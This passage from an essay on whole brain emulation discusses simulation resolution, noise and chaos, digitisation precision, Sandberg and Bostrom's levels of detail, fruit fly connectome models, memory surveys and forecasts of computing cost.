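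Modellers choose a time step based on the speed of the process, the stability of their numerical method and the error they can accept. They can check the error by halving the step and seeing whether the result changes. A model could update slow processes much less often than membrane voltage. Calcium signals in glia, the brain's support cells, last seconds or more, and changes in gene activity take minutes to hours.

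Modellers divide space in a similar way. They usually split a neuron's branches into compartments and treat the voltage within each as uniform. The usual guide is the length constant λ, the distance over which a steady voltage imposed at one point falls to about 37 per cent:

V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ).

Sandberg and Bostrom report a common guideline that a compartment's length should be 1/20 to 1/10 of the length constant λ. At 1/20 the voltage drops by about 5 per cent from one compartment to the next, and at 1/10 by nearly 10 per cent. For a length constant of 2 mm, this gives compartments of 100 to 200 micrometres, though heavily branched neurons need compartments of 10 micrometres or less.

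The exponential curve has no band limit, so the theorem sets no spacing for it. λ depends on the branch's thickness and electrical resistance, and the fraction reflects how much error the modeller will accept. Even a 10-micrometre compartment is 2,000 times as long as a 5 nm voxel is wide. The scan must be much finer because it has to follow thin branches to find what connects to what, whereas voltage changes smoothly along them.

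### Chaos and noise

Recovering a signal from samples is a different problem from simulating a system. Recovery uses measurements taken throughout the signal, and if they are evenly spaced, small measurement errors cause proportionately small errors in the result. A simulation starts from one state and calculates each later state from the one before, so any error in one step carries into the next.

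In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every 10 ms, an error of one part in a billion would become as large as the quantity itself after 30 doublings, or 0.3 seconds. Making the starting measurement ten times more precise would delay this by only about 33 ms. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it very plausible that the brain does too. If so, no emulation could follow the original brain's exact course for long, however fine the scan.

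They reply that an emulation does not need to follow that course. The brain works despite its own noise. If the model's errors are smaller than this noise, its behaviour is practically indistinguishable from something the original brain could have done. Two runs of such an emulation might also diverge from each other, and both could still behave as the original might have.

The reply works for errors that behave like noise, but a constant error can do harm even when it is smaller. Averaging over 10,000 independent moments reduces random noise of 20 microvolts to 0.2 microvolts, but leaves a constant error of 5 microvolts at 5. If every neuron in a model were slightly too easy to excite, the whole network might fire too much. Sandberg and Bostrom's condition therefore also needs to require that the errors leave the brain's long-run behaviour unchanged.

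The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis holds that a brain is incomputable because consciousness depends on unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. When Muehlhauser raised this view with Koene, Koene replied that Nicolelis had offered no evidence for it, and that brains work hard to be predictable, for example by having groups of neurons carry the same message. Unpredictable systems can still be computable. Computers routinely run chaotic equations, although they cannot reproduce one particular trajectory indefinitely.

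### Can an analog brain be digitised?

A related objection is that the brain is analog, so a digital emulation must lose some detail. The brain's voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, while a digital computer stores a limited number of values, each with a limited number of digits.

The reply has one part for time and another for amplitude. The theorem deals with time: fast enough sampling loses little or nothing between the samples. The rounding of amplitudes needs its own argument. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that rounding does no harm once it is smaller than the noise already present. A number with M bits can take 2^M values, and they give the ratio of signal to rounding error as approximately

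20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or about 6M decibels.

They note that in electrical recordings from brain tissue, neurons firing commonly cause fluctuations of about a millivolt, against background noise of tens of microvolts. With 10 microvolts of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100 to 1, or 40 decibels, which takes about 7 bits per sample to record. With 30 microvolts, the ratio is about 30 decibels, which takes about 5 bits, compared with the 16 bits used on compact discs.

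Five to seven bits may be enough to store such a recording, but running a model takes more. If a quantity changes over 100 seconds and the simulation updates every 0.1 ms, each update changes it by about a millionth of its range. Neighbouring values of a 7-bit number are about a hundredth of the range apart, so the computer would round away every change and the quantity would stay constant. Registering changes of a millionth takes about 20 bits, which ordinary computer arithmetic provides.

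A stronger version of the objection holds that the brain uses the unlimited precision of continuous quantities to compute things that no digital computer can. Sandberg and Bostrom, citing a 2001 paper by Chris Eliasmith, reply that brains are unlikely to achieve the necessary precision because they are noisy and consist of imperfect structures made of discrete atoms. Koene adds that an analog copy could not be infinitely precise either. The objection would therefore count equally against a replica made of living neurons.

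These replies rest on the weak assumption that anything below the noise is irrelevant. If 10,000 neurons carry the same faint signal with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise 100-fold and can reveal the signal. Rounding each neuron's value could erase that signal, because a value of 0.3 of a rounding step always rounds to zero. If the model first adds random noise about one step in size, the rounded values vary and their average stays close to 0.3. An emulation that includes realistic noise can therefore preserve faint signals even with coarse rounding, provided the noise is random. Sandberg and Bostrom see no evidence of hidden structure in the brain's noise. But part of the background in an electrical recording comes from the instrument (Chang and colleagues give 6.8 microvolts as the noise specification for a standard Neuropixels probe), and part comes from neurons too far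 away to identify. The activity of those neurons is signal to the cells they connect to, so a model that replaced it with random numbers would be wrong at any numerical precision.

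## Which level of detail matters, and what that does to forecasts

The first premise of the sampling argument is that the details that affect a brain's behaviour have a smallest scale. The theorem cannot supply that scale, because it takes a signal's band limit as given. The designers of compact discs could look up the limits of human hearing, but no comparable figure exists for the details that matter in a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom base this premise on scale separation, which means that a system's large or slow behaviour can be predicted without tracking its smaller or faster details.

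### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom's main example is a laser. Inside it, huge numbers of atoms interact with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field and produce a few modes, or patterns of light, that grow and fade. Equations for the modes predict the laser's behavior accurately without tracking individual atoms. In turbulence, by contrast, eddies of every size affect one another, so Sandberg and Bostrom hold that nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating all of the small-scale flow. That claim is too strong, since engineers routinely estimate the drag on a wing using coarse models with fitted corrections for small eddies. But those models predict averages, and an emulation has to reproduce the workings of one particular brain.

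Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one suitable cut-off between the atom and the whole organ. They concede that proving otherwise would show that whole brain emulation is infeasible. One possible cut-off is at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is inside the cell, where average concentrations might replace individual molecules.

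Small causes can have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating single neurons could influence sensory decisions. The stimulated neuron changes what the animal does whether or not anyone is recording, so a model needs either that neuron or a rule that reproduces its effect. Aliasing is similar in that something fine alters something coarse, but it is a measurement error that appears only in the record and can be removed by closer sampling.

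The difference affects what a modeller can safely discard. Filtering out fast detail before sampling protects the slow parts of a recording, but leaving fast detail out of a model can make the slow parts wrong, because neurons respond nonlinearly. Suppose that part of a neuron responds to the square of its input, and the input is a 100 Hz wave:

cos²(2π · 100t) = ½ + ½ cos(2π · 200t).

The input averages zero, but the response averages ½. A model that smoothed the wave away first would produce no response. If only the average response matters, the modeller can calculate the ½ from the wave's strength and ignore the individual cycles, which is called scale separation.

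### The levels and the poll

Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible models from 1 to 11, with higher numbers for finer detail. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons whose synapses change state. Level 5 adds the voltages, ion concentrations and ion channels in each part of a neuron, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. Levels 7 to 9 add, in turn, proteins, the states of protein complexes, and the positions of those complexes. Level 10 models single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions.

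An informal poll at the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. John Fiala, who introduced the ranking, thought an emulation needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain. He thought it probably needs level 6 or finer to capture the full contribution of ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells and the randomness of synapses to the brain's computation. The poll is weak evidence about biology because the roadmap lists only 13 participants, including an economist and several philosophers.

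The workshop matched this range of levels with a scan at 5×5×50 nm. But Sandberg and Bostrom say that if an emulation needs more detail than level 5, sharper images will help little. Its builders would instead need to map proteins, possibly their states, and metabolites or RNA. The workshop's scan might therefore be inadequate for level 6, the finest level in its range.

Silent synapses, for example, lack working AMPA receptors, the proteins that produce most fast excitatory signals, though stimulation can make these synapses active. In electron micrographs, they look the same as active synapses. Smaller voxels would not distinguish the two, because the metal stain does not reveal the receptors, which need their own label. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest array tomography, in which researchers stain and image the same ultrathin slices several times with different labels.

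This is a problem for the fourth premise, that the samples capture enough to run the brain. Electron micrographs contain some clues to function. For example, synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side are mostly excitatory, and those with a thin layer appear to be inhibitory. It is still unclear how much more of a synapse's function can be read from its shape.

### What a fly's wiring can predict

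The best test so far of how much wiring alone can explain comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using a connectome from electron microscopy. Every neuron follows the same equation:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T.

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), g the input from other neurons and T a time constant of 20 ms. Without input, v gradually returns to V₀. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike raises or lowers g in the receiving neurons, depending on the predicted neurotransmitter, by an amount proportional to the number of connecting synapses. Shiu and colleagues took every parameter from earlier work except the effect of a single synapse, which they set themselves.

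Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons triggered a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. That neuron fired in every run with the real connection weights, but in only one of 100 runs with randomly shuffled weights.

They then tested predictions on living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, though predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87 per cent. Across all 164 predictions they tested, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent excluding these 106. Some of the successes were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress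 feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

Neurons in the model never fire without input, so switching on an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect. This may be why the model missed a cell type that drives feeding, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, a class of chemical signals, had the same effect as silencing the cell, which suggests that Usnea works partly through chemistry absent from the wiring diagram.

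Shiu and colleagues also left out the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, electrical synapses, hunger and other internal states, and neurons that signal without spikes. Finer images might help find electrical synapses but wouldn't supply most of the rest. The connection weights are fixed, so the model cannot learn. Because the connectome came from one fly and the experiments used others, the tests concern circuits that flies share. They don't show whether the model retained anything the scanned fly had learned.

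### Adding a body

Work in 2026 connected such models to simulated bodies. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends the approach to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, without retuning Shiu and colleagues' parameters. The new connectome is missing many connections from Kenyon cells, which help to store memories of smells. These cells average 36.6 outgoing connections in it, compared with about 200 in an earlier scan of a whole fly brain. An error of that size might not affect walking, but it would be serious for anyone trying to preserve one fly's memories.

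A group at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States used machine learning to link the fruit fly connectome to a detailed digital body. In the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 许 (2026) describes how they connected 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control them, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their own neurons. When they cued the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn.

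Lifelike movement is weaker evidence when training has shaped the model. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* covers a study in which a network based on a nematode worm's connectome controlled a simulated fruit fly's body, so the right behaviour can come from the wrong brain. The study appeared two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the work "still very much a work-in-progress".

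In September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source Mineault could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

### Where memories are stored

Emulating a particular person also requires that person's memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12 per cent for the first group and 7 per cent for the second, so the results may not represent the field.

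Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. They disagreed about the level of detail needed to recover a memory from a brain, but a majority thought it would be necessary to measure the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The two majority views are compatible, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptors.

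The survey also asked about a brain preserved with its structure intact but no activity. The median estimate of the chance that it would hold enough information to decode at least some memories was 41 per cent, with one cluster of answers near 75 per cent and another near 10. The median for an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had first recorded from the same animal's brain cells.

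There is good evidence that long-term memories depend on stable structure, since they can survive a temporary halt in brain activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues add that blocking protein production disrupts memories as they form, but does not affect recall six or more days after training. However, stable structure includes molecules as well as wiring. Cooling can make dendritic spines disappear and rewarming can bring them back in the same places, which suggests that something other than the spines retains their positions.

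Shiu and colleagues also note that in the worm *C. elegans*, wiring alone does not predict well how activity spreads between neurons, apparently because some signals travel outside synapses. An emulation also needs rules for changing its synapses. Without them, Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to resemble a severely confused mind unable to form new long-term memories. Wiring and transmitter types seem to be enough to predict many simple reflexes, but the case that they are enough for an individual's memory and learning is much weaker, and no one has tested it directly.

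### How the level changes the date

The choice of level greatly affects forecasts. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time, and the first year in which a million dollars would buy it. Computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years on their faster trend, based on supercomputer prices, and every 6.4 years on their slower trend, based on ordinary computers.

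| Level | Operations per second | Faster trend | Slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: metabolites | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8: states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10: single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Moving from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the computing demand by 10,000, which delays the forecast date by 14 years on one trend and 26 on the other. The increase comes from more calculation per update and more updates per second. Voxel size doesn't affect it, and the same scan could serve both levels.

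The figures are rough, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge. Their inputs for level 4 are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸. With that correction, moving to level 5 would add about 11 or 19 years to the forecast.

For a project with a billion dollars, they subtract about 11 years from the faster dates and 19 from the slower ones, which puts level 4 computing in about 2008 or 2023. The slower trend was much closer. In 2022 Frontier, a US machine that cost roughly $600 million, became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test.

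Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips, rather than computing speed. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected storage to be easier to obtain than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One modern graphics chip is fast enough but has less than a third of a terabyte. Simulations with simplified neurons on large clusters have approached the scale of a human brain, which shows that the hardware can run networks of that size, but nobody yet has the wiring of a human brain to put into them.

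### Forecasts that allow for not knowing

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) treats the required level of detail as unknown. It simulates 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it picks a budget between a million and a billion dollars and draws a level at random from a bell curve centred near level 5. The level determines the computing demand. The simulation then draws dates for three conditions: affordable hardware, a working scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model. Emulation arrives once all three are met.

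The median date was 2064 in the modelled futures where brain emulation arrived, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In 20 per cent of all futures, computers never became powerful enough. With a different set of historical data on computing, that figure rose to 51 per cent, and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck. Sandberg describes the inputs as largely "the author's own guesses".

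In the model, the level of detail affects how much computing an emulation needs, but not how long the scanner or the neuroscience takes. This is a weakness, because a level that required mapping proteins throughout the brain would probably delay both. The model's dates also assume that the scan-interpretation problem has a solution.

More recent forecasts are later. The median respondent to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey gave even odds of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For a human, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200. The survey did not fix a level of detail, so these dates combine different views about what an emulation requires. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away.

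Zanichelli and colleagues set a demanding minimum standard for what counts as an emulation. It includes a verified connectome, neurons divided into compartments, connections that can grow and disappear, and several interacting systems of chemical signals. They also require a time resolution of microseconds or faster, at least 100 times finer than the roadmap's suggested step of 0.1 ms. They offer this as a definition and have not shown that a faithful emulation needs every item. No existing model scores highly on all the features they rate.

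They describe rapid progress in mapping neurons and much less in working out how they function. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger than those of a fish larva. Better software has cut the cost of correcting traced neurons to about that of imaging them. But researchers still cannot reliably infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, and they rarely have structure and activity data from the same animal.

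Zanichelli and colleagues think it is still unresolved which biological details are necessary. They propose to find out by collecting wiring, molecular and activity data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a suitable test in 2008, which was to build the most detailed model possible, remove one kind of detail at a time, and see when its behaviour noticeably changes.
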